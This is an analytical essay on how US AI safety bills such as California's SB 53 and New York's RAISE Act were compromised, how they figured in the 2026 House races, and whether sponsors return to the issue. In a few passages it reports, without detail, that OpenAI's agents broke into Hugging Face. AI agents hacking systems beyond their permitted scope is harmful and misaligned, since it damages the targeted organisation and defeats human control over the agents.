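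Holding out can also work because opinions change. Ro Khanna was one of eight members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024. They wrote that the bill was "skewed" towards extreme scenarios and hypothetical existential risks. By November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Khanna had co-sponsored a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

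A sponsor who had held out in 2025 might therefore have found more allies a year later. But nobody could have relied on that, and in the meantime California would have had no law requiring developers to report dangerous incidents. California's modest law also didn't stop other states from going further, as Illinois did when it added yearly outside audits.

### Avoiding blame

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equivalent gains. He listed ways to avoid blame, including keeping a dangerous issue off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, and waiting until it is clear which position is popular before joining it.

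If companies move jobs out of the state, critics can blame an AI law that was too strict. If an AI system helps cause a disaster, they can ask why the legislature did nothing. A modest law offers politicians some protection against both complaints, because it bans no product but still lets them say that the state acted.

A modest bill also leaves some decisions to others. Developers choose the safety tests in their own frameworks, and Newsom's experts chose much of what SB 53 covers. In Illinois, where SB 315 met little opposition, most legislators could take a position that was already politically safe.

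Weaver's theory fits those legislators and the governors better than the sponsors. The easiest way for Wiener or Bores to avoid blame over AI was to work on something else, as nearly all their colleagues did. A sponsor may also be easy to blame after a disaster, because critics can check the earlier draft for safeguards missing from the law. A legislator who thought mainly about blame would hesitate to sponsor a first law of any strength.

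After a frightening incident, fear of blame gives reluctant politicians a reason to stop blocking a bill. In *'I'm not a doomer'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia predicted that if Congress did nothing and something happened, Americans would be even angrier with Congress than with President Trump. He put the probability at more than 95 per cent. He was arguing to his colleagues, so the figure is rhetoric, but he evidently thought fear of blame might persuade them.

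### Explanations without an electoral motive

The sponsors may simply have wanted the best policy they could get. The same formula applies, with the good a law does in place of the credit it earns. Suppose the chances of enactment are still 80 per cent for the modest bill and 30 per cent for the strong one, and a failed bill does no good. A sponsor who thinks the strong law would do twice as much good as the modest one should settle for the modest one, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2. Holding out makes sense only if the strong law would do more than about 2.7 times as much good.

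A sincere sponsor and a credit-seeking one would therefore often write the same bill. Their choices differ only if the strong law would be much better than the modest one but would earn the sponsor little extra credit. A sincere sponsor who believes that disclosure does almost nothing and that limits on release would prevent a catastrophe should hold out for the limits, while a credit-seeking sponsor would accept a disclosure bill to get it signed.

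Some people think disclosure should come first in any case, because a legislature that writes detailed standards before anyone knows which safeguards work best might require the wrong ones. SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower rules could give officials evidence for better standards later. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that existing law protected employees only if they reported illegal conduct, whereas SB 53 also protects those who report dangers that are legal.

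This is a good argument for SB 53, but it doesn't explain Wiener's change of course very well. He had already tried to pass a bill with much heavier duties, and he attributed its replacement to what had happened to the liability approach, without saying he had come to think disclosure was better. The argument may explain more about the experts, the governor and legislators who had never supported SB 1047.

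Expert advice is a stronger explanation, because Wiener waited for the report and then used it. But Newsom had chosen the experts. Following their advice made the bill both better informed and easier for Newsom to sign, so a sponsor who wanted either result would have followed it.

Legal risk matters too, though it doesn't clearly favour disclosure. US courts sometimes treat a duty to publish information as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Alan Rozenshtein, the other host, explained that courts let government require companies to disclose information in a commercial setting if it is factual and uncontroversial. Wiener knew the danger from his time as a local official in San Francisco. He had passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court.

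A law built on liability would be less exposed to a free-speech challenge, so that risk can't explain the move from SB 1047 to SB 53. It may explain the design of SB 53's disclosure rules. Rozenshtein suggested that SB 53 could survive such a challenge because companies mostly have to report what they have already done. Wiener said that a company with no safety policy could comply by admitting it, but the enacted text requires large developers to write a framework and follow it.

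The simplest explanation is that Wiener settled for a bill that could pass. He mentioned in passing that bills letting private citizens sue are very hard to get through the California legislature, although such suits would make a law easier to enforce. He had plainly learned which provisions would fail. This explains nearly everything about SB 53, but not why he wanted a law in the first place. A desire for credit could be part of the reason.

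Wiener told the hosts that 2025 was his first year without a single veto and that he was "basking in the glow" of it. But he was referring to all of his bills that year, and a legislator who cared only about policy would also be pleased to see them become law.

### The Klobuchar–Cruz proposal

In September 2026 the US Senate faced a similar choice. Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senator Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week.

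Warner told Reuters that he was reviewing the bill, but he did not say he supported it. He thought it was well intentioned but focused too much on reporting incidents after they happen. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. The same complaint could apply to parts of the three state laws, although they also require companies to publish safety plans in advance.

The proposal may not have been so modest. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), another Reuters report from the same week, said negotiators were discussing letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The government might also be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Those powers would go beyond any of the three state laws.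 The senators had not published a text, and Warner may have seen a version without these powers or with weak ones.

Negotiators were also considering preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A modest federal law could therefore remove stronger state laws and leave people with less protection than if nothing had passed, whereas a modest state law adds to whatever exists. Wiener had told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he would welcome a good federal law but that a "watered-down" one with preemption would be a problem. Someone who values the state laws might accept a modest bill in Sacramento but oppose a similar one in Washington.

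Informed critics can put pressure on the sponsor of a weak proposal. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have displaced SB 53 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft required outside evaluators to assess frontier models, and it allowed the government to seek a court order against a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and inconsistent with Anthropic's reputation. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team soon said the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

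Within about a year, the idea of a modest bill had changed enough that advocates were calling a bill weak even though it required outside evaluation, which California and New York had left out of their laws.

The Klobuchar–Cruz talks had stopped before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that no committee would act before voters went to the polls. Cruz said he was frustrated and that there was no bipartisan agreement yet. On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

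Warner was campaigning for a fourth term, and a request that any senator could block was an easy way to take a position and put a Republican on record against it. Groseclose and McCarty's model predicts this. But Warner had told Reuters that a set of safety protocols was the only thing Congress could get done in the short term, and that a new federal agency might follow. His disagreement with Klobuchar was partly about which limited step to take first.

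The calculation also depends on President Trump, who Business Standard reported had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. If he would veto any bill, every proposal has a low chance of enactment, and the credit for passing it hardly matters. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent for both bills, and *F*, *v* and *c* are unchanged. The strong bill's failure then needs to earn legislators only about 1.5 points more than the modest bill's failure for the strong bill to be the better choice. Legislators therefore have a reason to write stronger bills when the president is hostile, even though they would have a reason to compromise with a governor who might sign.

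This could help explain why members of Congress proposed much stronger measures than the states had passed, including a ban on superintelligence. However, they were also writing after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would have given sincere legislators more reason for alarm than they had in 2025.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Klobuchar and Cruz had introduced their bill. In a late November Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress". Schumer's office was promising comprehensive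 legislation from the new majority. Any bill that had not passed by early January would have to start again.

Democrats who had hoped for a better deal after the election got a stronger position, as Gilmour's argument would suggest. We can't tell whether that hope contributed to the stalled talks, since Klobuchar said in mid-September that she was still working towards an agreement. But with 56 seats, Senate Democrats still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

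Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was already rewriting it. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues note that she might go ahead without him. That would probably please the advocates who had criticised Anthropic's draft, but it would make the bill harder to get past the Senate and the president.

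## Did writing a first AI law help its sponsors in the 2026 elections?

Two sponsors of the first AI safety laws ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Alex Bores lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June, and Scott Wiener won San Francisco's seat on 3 November. Their AI laws attracted large sums from organised groups in both races, and some of the money in New York was spent on defeating Bores. There is no good evidence on whether writing an AI law won or lost either man any votes.

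### Bores's defeat in Manhattan

New York's 12th district is overwhelmingly Democratic, so the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to go to Congress. With 87 per cent of votes counted, Micah Lasher had about 39 per cent and Alex Bores about 35 per cent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Lasher started with most of the local advantages. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes him as a former aide to both the retiring representative, Jerry Nadler, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Both men endorsed him, as did many of the district's influential Democratic clubs. He had also been policy director to Governor Kathy Hochul, who also endorsed him. Six months earlier, Bores had got his law signed by accepting Hochul's weaker version, but that compromise didn't win him her support.

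Some reports named Lasher, who also sat in the state Assembly, as a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, but this is unconfirmed. Either way, he did not run as an opponent of AI rules. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and wanted to restrict the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that had taken an interest in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." A New Yorker who liked the RAISE Act could therefore vote for Lasher without voting against AI regulation, so the result does not show what voters thought of the law.

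Bores put AI safety at the centre of his campaign and presented the RAISE Act as proof that he could deliver the stronger federal rules he was promising. His team called the act only a "first step", Janssen (2026) reported in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* on the day of the primary.

### The money for and against Bores

Most of the outside money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Transformer's figures show how the large sums were split.

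| Source | Amount | Purpose | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $8 million | Defeat Bores | Investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, AI company Perplexity |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Over $13 million | Elect Bores | The Public First network, with indirect funding from Anthropic |
| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million | Elect Bores | Cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen |
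| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million | Elect Bores | AI workers and people with links to the AI safety and effective altruism movements |
| Michael Bloomberg | At least $10 million | Elect Lasher | Bloomberg himself |

AI-related groups spent more than $27 million, over $19 million of it supporting Bores. Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, claimed that his side had spent $21 million through five groups. The groups supporting Bores outspent the super PAC by more than two to one, so headlines about the industry's attack on him can be misleading. But if Bloomberg's money is added to Leading the Future's, large outside spenders gave the two candidates roughly equal help, about $18 million for Lasher's side and $19 million for Bores's.

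Donors began rewarding Bores before his bill, the RAISE Act, became law. When he announced his campaign in October 2025, the legislature had passed the bill but Hochul had not signed it. He raised $1.2 million on the first day, apparently a record for a House candidate, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, urged readers to donate, and many commenters said they had given the maximum of $7,000.

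Donors gave to Bores while his bill still carried its original fines and might have been vetoed. If they had been giving him credit for an enacted law, they should have waited for the governor to sign it. Their donations look more like a reward for taking a position and fighting for it, so a failed bill might have earned Bores a good deal of support, at least from these donors. A sponsor who depended on such donors would therefore have had less reason to compromise.

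In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill, Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores. Hochul's amendment made the law much milder, which may have helped to get it signed, but the group still went on to spend more in his district than it had spent on any other race.

One explanation is that the group cared less about the law's text than about influencing other politicians. Alyssa Cass, a strategist working with Bores, told Janssen that the group wanted members of Congress to believe "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". In reply, Leading the Future called any claim that it opposed regulation "flat wrong" and said it wanted a national framework.

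Transformer compares its strategy to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and other candidates could see that opposing the industry might hurt their own chances of winning.

Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analytics company, and for taking donations from its employees. They also criticised his support from rival super PACs. Politicians who followed the race knew it was about the RAISE Act, but a voter who saw only these attacks would have learned little about the law or why a technology group objected to its author.

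The attacks on Bores may even have helped him. They turned a local primary into a national story and brought him plenty of favourable coverage, and the backlash drew more money from AI safety groups. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote. Lasher's also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, so Bores gained mainly as the other candidates' chances fell. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, while polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

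Bores's defeat is therefore weak evidence that the law hurt him. Without the law, he would have run as a two-term state legislator with far less money and national attention against the chosen successor of a popular incumbent, and he might have lost by much more. Some of the $19 million may also have had little effect because much of it arrived late, and advertisements paid for with AI money may have put some voters off.

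### Wiener's victory in San Francisco

California's primaries put all candidates on one ballot and send the top two to the general election, whatever their party. In the June primary Wiener came first with about 41 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Scott Wiener?*. His opponent in November was another Democrat, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former technology worker and organiser for Bernie Sanders, finished third and later endorsed Chan.

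Chan conceded the day after the general election, when Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. She said she saw no path to victory but expected the margin to "narrow significantly", so Wiener's final margin was probably smaller than 11 points.

Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic, put more than $3 million behind Wiener. The figure appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview Wiener gave MIT Technology Review hours after his victory. *Media Monitor* says his campaign received the money, but federal contribution limits rule out a direct gift of that size. Gazetteer SF had earlier corrected a similar report about $500,000, which went to a super PAC supporting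 Wiener, not his campaign.

In October 2025, Transformer expected industry super PACs to attack both Wiener and Bores. By the New York primary, Leading the Future had opposed only Bores. If it chose targets by the strength of their proposals, it should have attacked Wiener first, because he wrote SB 1047. Perhaps SB 53 had made him more acceptable to the industry. He was also better known and would have been harder to beat, which made him a worse target if the group wanted to make an example of someone.

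### How Wiener used his AI bills

On his campaign page *AI That Benefits Everyone*, Scott Wiener claims to be the first American legislator to stand up to the large technology companies and win broad rules on AI. The page lists both of his main AI bills under his legislative record. It credits the vetoed SB 1047 with starting the most consequential national conversation that any state AI bill had produced, and says he fought for SB 53 through two full legislative sessions. The failed bill and the modest law made a better story together than either would have alone, because Wiener could use them to show both how far he had been willing to go and that he could get a law passed.

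According to the page, his legislation also created CalCompute, "a publicly owned AI compute cluster", but SB 53 only set up a consortium to plan it.

Wiener's spokesman used the laws to draw a contrast with Chan, telling Gazetteer SF that Wiener had written "landmark" AI safety laws that served as a model for the rest of the country, and that he "won't be learning on the job like Supervisor Chan". This was sensible because a record of passing laws is one of the few things a candidate can offer that rivals with similar views can't copy. Mission Local (2026) compared the three main candidates before the primary and found that all of them wanted to regulate AI.

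Not all the remaining differences favoured Wiener. Chakrabarti proposed a federal agency that would license AI developers to train their models, which was stricter than anything in SB 53. Chan doubted that the technology was as powerful as people claimed, thought it might be a bubble, and said her priority would be to prevent AI from taking jobs. She and Chakrabarti supported a moratorium on data centres, which Wiener opposed. A voter who worried mainly about jobs or electricity might have preferred Chan even after learning about SB 53.

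AI safety was also far from the main theme of Wiener's campaign. In August the campaign launched a parody chatbot that impersonated Chan. SFist's *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* (2026) describes its suggested topics, which were local ones such as "Blocking Housing" and "Derailing Public Transit". Campaigns choose attacks they think will move votes, and Wiener's chose housing, buses and live music. Wiener apologised and took the chatbot down after critics, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker whose seat he was seeking, condemned it as an attack on a woman of colour.

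Wiener's victory statement followed the same order of priorities. It began with building millions of homes and mentioned AI late in a long list, as its example of an area where people rather than "massive corporations" should decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*.

### The charge of watering down SB 53

Chakrabarti criticized Wiener for the modesty of SB 53. In April 2026, after an AI-funded super PAC entered the race on Wiener's side, he said that Wiener had met industry lobbyists and then weakened the bill until it was "practically meaningless". New India Abroad reports his specific complaints that Wiener had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, which in the final law covers only certain employees who work on safety.

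Chakrabarti also attributed to Wiener almost exactly the motive that the electoral account would suggest: "Scott Wiener gets to say he's regulating AI because he knows that's popular." He said that the companies could carry on much as before and that the super PAC was Wiener's reward.

The complaint about the fine has some merit. Chakrabarti said that AI companies spend $1 million every 20 minutes, or about $26 billion a year. Only the largest developers plausibly spend that much, but their models are the ones people worry about most. Other reporting supports the claim that the bill got weaker. When Newsom signed it, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that it had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener's account of adding the expert group's recommendations in 2025 could also be true, since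 the bill could have gained provisions in the summer and lost some before the final vote.

It is harder to show that the super PAC money rewarded weakening the bill. The Public First network spent more than four times as much on Bores as on Wiener, although Bores had no part in SB 53 and had originally proposed fines of up to $30 million. That spending fits a group that wanted to elect sponsors of AI safety laws. It doesn't completely rule out Chakrabarti's suspicion, because Anthropic could accept both men's final laws, and a company may prefer to help politicians whose rules it can easily follow.

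In the MIT Technology Review interview, Wiener attributed Public First's support to his record, saying that no other American lawmaker had proposed AI regulation or got it enacted before he did. Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a fuller account of the interview, adds that he considered the attacks on this support deeply cynical. His answer is evidence for the credit argument because it attributes organised support to his being first, though he had every reason to prefer that explanation to his opponents'.

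The claim to be first is also too broad. Colorado enacted a law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, more than a year before SB 53, so Wiener was first only if "AI regulation" means rules on catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

His answer addressed the money but not the charge of watering down. The closest he has come to answering that charge is an earlier remark, from 2025, that the liability approach of SB 1047 "didn't fly". On his campaign page, he concedes part of the criticism, saying that "transparency is not enough" and that developers should have to meet minimum safety standards.

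Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Wiener regarded the narrower law as a mistake. That would have been awkward for a legislator who had only ever proposed a modest bill. But Wiener had a stronger defence by September 2026, because he could point out that he had first sent the governor a stronger bill, which Newsom vetoed.

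At a debate in October, Wiener said that he had regulated AI, and Chan focused on the money, questioning his independence because an AI-backed group had spent millions to support him (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). The two also argued about the San Francisco Public Press' coverage of AI. In the outlet's own account, *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates*, Stoll (2026) complained that the facts got lost in the exchange.

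The support that came with writing an AI law gave opponents something to attack. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores over support from rival AI money, and in San Francisco Chan did the same to Wiener. Voters can easily understand that a company affected by a law is helping to elect its author, even if they can't judge the size of a fine. A sponsor who receives $3 million in such support probably still gains from it, but by less than the full value of the advertising.

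### What else could explain the results

Wiener's law may have helped him and Bores's law may have hurt him, or AI may have made no difference to either candidate. Endorsements alone might explain Bores's defeat. They can't explain Wiener's victory as simply, because the state and local Democratic parties backed him, while Pelosi, Senator Adam Schiff and large labour groups backed Chan. Housing, Israel and name recognition could each have mattered more than AI in either city.

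Wiener's wider record makes it especially hard to credit SB 53 with helping him. He has written more than 100 laws, on subjects from housing to transgender rights, and had held elected office in San Francisco since 2010. Many of his supporters told the Los Angeles Times that they valued his effectiveness as a legislator. They were crediting him for passing laws in general, and their view would hardly have changed without SB 53.

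The two races also took place at different times, and an AI safety law may have helped a candidate more in November than in June. Bores's primary came three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, reported that canvassers in San Francisco had earlier heard only general questions about AI but were now preparing for harder ones.

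A national exit poll by NBC News suggests that many voters cared about AI by the 2026 elections. Sixty-five per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But the question combined the two subjects, so the figures include people angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill as well as people who feared a catastrophe. The poll also didn't measure whom these voters preferred in a contest like San Francisco's, where both candidates wanted regulation. No published poll appears to have asked voters in either district whether a candidate's AI law had influenced them, or whether they knew who wrote it.

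Two results would be too few to show whether writing an AI law helped, even if the races had been more alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that other factors typically push a candidate's vote share 10 points above or below what an observer would have predicted. Averaging two races reduces that noise only to about 7 points, so a 2-point gain from writing an AI law would be impossible to detect. Reducing the noise to 1 point would take about 100 races. Yet a 2-point gain can matter a great deal to a candidate. On the count reported after the primary, Bores would have won if just over 2 per cent of all voters had switched to him from Lasher.

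The evidence about money is much better, because the groups involved said or showed what they were responding to. Leading the Future chose Bores as its only target while his bill awaited signature, people worried about AI risk immediately sent him large donations, and Wiener attributed Public First's support to his laws. A named bill made it easy for people across the country to identify two state legislators as allies or enemies, though some of these donors would probably have supported any candidate who spoke as strongly about AI safety.

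After the New York primary, Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue but that opposing the industry "might not be catastrophic either". Leading the Future issued a subdued statement and claimed no great triumph. Legislators considering an AI bill could be deterred by the $8 million in attacks on Bores, or encouraged that the same bill brought in $19 million to answer them. Wiener's victory makes the encouraging interpretation more attractive, regardless of what decided the vote in San Francisco.

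## Does taking credit for a law weaken the reason to return to its subject?

A legislator who has gained donations, attention or a new office from one AI law has less credit left to claim on the subject, but also has a reputation that can make further work on it worthwhile. Returning to the subject means introducing, or working to pass, another measure on the same risks, so a sponsor who moves to Congress and writes a federal bill on them counts as having returned.

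### Reasons to move on

A sponsor can claim credit for the first law on a subject only once. Reporters who covered the signing of a first-in-the-nation law have less reason to cover an amendment that raises a fine or widens a definition. Specialists may think more of the amendment than of the original law, but a sponsor who wanted a wide audience will probably get less attention for it.

A second bill also implies that the first was inadequate. A sponsor who told voters that a law would protect them from catastrophe has to explain why they need more protection, and an opponent can quote the press release from the signing. This hurts the sponsor less if they called the law a first step from the start, as Alex Bores's campaign did with the RAISE Act, or if AI systems have changed so much since the signing that nobody could have expected the law to cover them.

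A legislator with a small staff can carry only a limited number of serious bills in a session, so amending an existing law leaves less time for other bills. A new subject still offers the chance to claim credit for the first law on it, and may have fewer organised opponents.

The public may ask for less once a law exists. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that regulation can calm people who feel threatened even when it does little to the organisations that threaten them. Adler and Wilkerson, in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving*, make the milder claim that many of a legislator's supporters care more about whether somebody deals with a problem than about how.

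Campaigners have worried about this too. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, quote TheClean.org, a renewable energy coalition that opposed a US climate bill in 2009. It expected President Obama to sign the bill "with great fanfare" and asked whether the public would conclude "that the problem is solved". Buisseret and Bernhardt also cite Gupta's argument that small victories can lose a movement supporters by making its cause look less urgent.

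Any reassurance from an AI law would mainly affect people who follow the subject, since a voter who has never heard of SB 53 can't be reassured by it. Donors and journalists have heard of it, and they might decide that California has dealt with AI safety and turn to something else.

Success can also take a sponsor out of the legislature. A state senator who wins a seat in Congress can no longer introduce amendments to the state law, vote for them or bargain with the governor over them. Scott Wiener's election to the House will put him in this position with SB 53. He can work on the same risks in Washington, but as one new member among 435. A sponsor who gives up a seat to run for higher office and loses has no vote in either place. In both cases the state legislature loses the member who knows the law best, even if that person still cares just as much about the subject.

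The next legislator to take up the subject may have more freedom. Someone who didn't write the first law can call it too weak without admitting a mistake, and can claim to be the first to address whatever it left out, as Senator Jerry McNerney did in California. A state may therefore lose an experienced sponsor to promotion without ending its work on the issue.

### Reasons to come back

Someone who owns an issue is known as the person to trust on it. The political scientist John Petrocik developed the idea in the 1990s to explain presidential campaigns, in which candidates try to talk about the issues on which voters already trust their party. A single legislator can own an issue among the smaller group of people who follow it.

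A second bill takes less work for the sponsor of a first AI law, who already has a text with settled definitions, staff who know the opponents' arguments, and allies who helped last time. Having sponsored an AI safety law, the legislator also needs to do little to persuade a donor worried about AI catastrophes that they take the risk seriously, but that donor would notice if they dropped the subject.

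*Policy Dimensionality and Sponsorship Patterns* describes sponsorship as a signal that legislators care about an issue and want other people to associate them with it, even when they don't intend to pass the bill. A sponsor who returns to the subject for this reason may therefore be content with a bill that never passes.

There is less evidence that individuals own issues than that parties do, and findings about parties may not apply to individuals. *Explaining the allocation of legislative specialization* (2023) similarly distinguishes a party's specialisation from the specialisation legislators develop by concentrating on their committees' subjects.

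Passing a policy in instalments, such as an audit requirement one year and higher fines the next, gives a sponsor more than one occasion to claim credit. Frequent small announcements worked well in the email experiment by Grimmer and colleagues, which gives legislators a reason to keep making them. But the emails might have worked just as well if they had described unrelated benefits, so a sponsor could do equally well by moving from AI to housing and then to buses.

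A stronger provision can restore some of the lost novelty, as yearly outside audits did for Illinois. Sponsors can claim credit only for adding what earlier laws left out, so a modest first law leaves its sponsor more to claim later than a strong one would. But the sponsor has to add the provision before a legislator in another state does.

Rivals can also make it politically risky for a sponsor to leave a law as it is. Saikat Chakrabarti attacked Wiener for weakening SB 53, and a candidate can answer that charge by proposing something tougher. If voters judge below-average laws as harshly as respondents in the benchmark experiment judged below-average grants, a sponsor whose law was once the only one of its kind will look worse to them as other states pass stricter ones.

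### When returning is worth it

The arguments on both sides fit into a simple rule. A sponsor who cares only about political reward returns if:

*p* × (*gF* + *R*) − *D* > *K*

Here *p* is the chance that the second bill becomes law, *F* is the credit from a first law, and *g* is the share of that credit still available. *R* is the value of a reputation on the issue, *D* is the loss from admitting that the first law fell short, and *K* is the value of working on the next-best subject.

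The table uses invented numbers: *p* = 0.5, *F* = 10, *g* = 0.3, *D* = 1 and *K* = 4, except where a row changes one of them.

| Sponsor's situation | *R* | Value of returning | Returns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation on the issue | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Strong reputation | 8 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Strong reputation, but the second bill has a 40 per cent chance | 8 | 3.4 | No |
| Strong reputation, but admitting weakness costs 3 | 8 | 2.5 | No |
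| Moderate reputation | 4 | 2.5 | No |
| Moderate reputation, and rivals attack the first law, so that returning repairs some damage (*D* = −1) | 4 | 4.5 | Yes |

In the first row, the sponsor expects 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 from a second bill and does better by moving on, which is worth 4. In the second row, the sponsor expects 0.5 × 11 − 1 = 4.5 and does better by returning. With the other numbers unchanged, the sponsor returns only if the reputation is worth more than 7. Novelty matters less than one might expect, since even if the second law earned as much credit as the first (*g* = 1), a sponsor with no reputation to gain would expect 4 from returning, the same as from moving on.

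Under the rule, taking credit can weaken a sponsor's reason to work on the subject without stopping the sponsor from returning to it. A legislator with no earlier law and no reputation would value a first bill with the same chance of passing at 0.5 × 10 = 5. The sponsor with a strong reputation values a second bill at 4.5, but still returns because 4.5 is more than 4. The reputation would have to be worth 9 to make the second bill as attractive as the first.

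The formula multiplies *R* by *p*, which weakens the case for returning by assuming that the sponsor's reputation helps only if the second bill passes. If donors and activists reward the attempt, as they did when they gave to Bores before the governor had signed anything, then *R* should not be multiplied by *p*. A reputation worth just over 3.5 would then be enough to justify returning. Sponsors who rely on such supporters should return more readily, though they may introduce some bills mainly to please those supporters.

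A sponsor who cares about the policy also counts the good a second law would do as a reason to return. That sponsor may return even with no reputation at stake, so a return doesn't by itself show which motive the sponsor had.

### Politicians who need the problem

A reputation for fighting a danger loses value if the danger goes away. *The Need for Enemies*, by Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues, starts with Winston Churchill, whom British voters removed from office in 1945 as soon as the war was won. The paper models how a politician who is good at a task can gain by leaving it unfinished.

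In the model, two national politicians compete in a country with active insurgents. Both politicians and all voters want peace, but one politician is more likely to defeat the insurgents. The politician in power first decides where to fight. Voters see the result and hold an election, and the winner can fight wherever insurgents remain. Once a place is at peace, voters there no longer need the abler politician's skill, and they can't promise in advance to re-elect that politician anyway. The abler politician may therefore choose not to fight. The less able one always fights, because an unsolved problem helps the rival.

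A small example shows the incentive. Suppose the more able politician is in power and the insurgents are active everywhere. His chance of re-election is 60 per cent, 10 points above even odds. If he fights everywhere, with a 60 per cent chance of success in each place, he can expect to lose 60 per cent of that 10-point advantage, which lowers his chance of re-election by 6 points, to 54 per cent.

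Now suppose the insurgents suffer a setback that raises any attack's chance of success by half, to 90 per cent. His electoral advantage while they remain rises from 10 points to 15, because voters can expect more from him after the election. Fighting now therefore reduces his chance of re-election by 13.5 points, from 65 per cent to 51.5 per cent. The chance of peace has risen by half, but the electoral loss from pursuing it has more than doubled. If he values office highly enough, the better chance of defeating the insurgents makes him less willing to fight now. The temptation to wait is greatest where voters respond most to results.

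Fergusson and colleagues looked for this pattern in Colombia. Voters elected Álvaro Uribe president in 2002 on a promise to crack down on the FARC, the guerrilla group that had killed his father. In 2008 the FARC suffered three major setbacks within about four months. The army killed one FARC leader and rescued the group's best-known hostage, and the death of the group's founder became public. The researchers compared government attacks and clashes with guerrillas in 917 municipalities in the year before and the year after these setbacks. Uribe had held televised town meetings in 95 of the municipalities, which they took as a sign that he thought votes there were worth pursuing.

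In the places Uribe had visited, military actions fell from about 1.54 a year per municipality to 0.55. Elsewhere they fell from 0.68 to 0.24. As the model predicts, the drop was more than twice as large in the places that mattered more to him. This difference remained after adjusting for geography, and the same comparison for a year earlier showed none.

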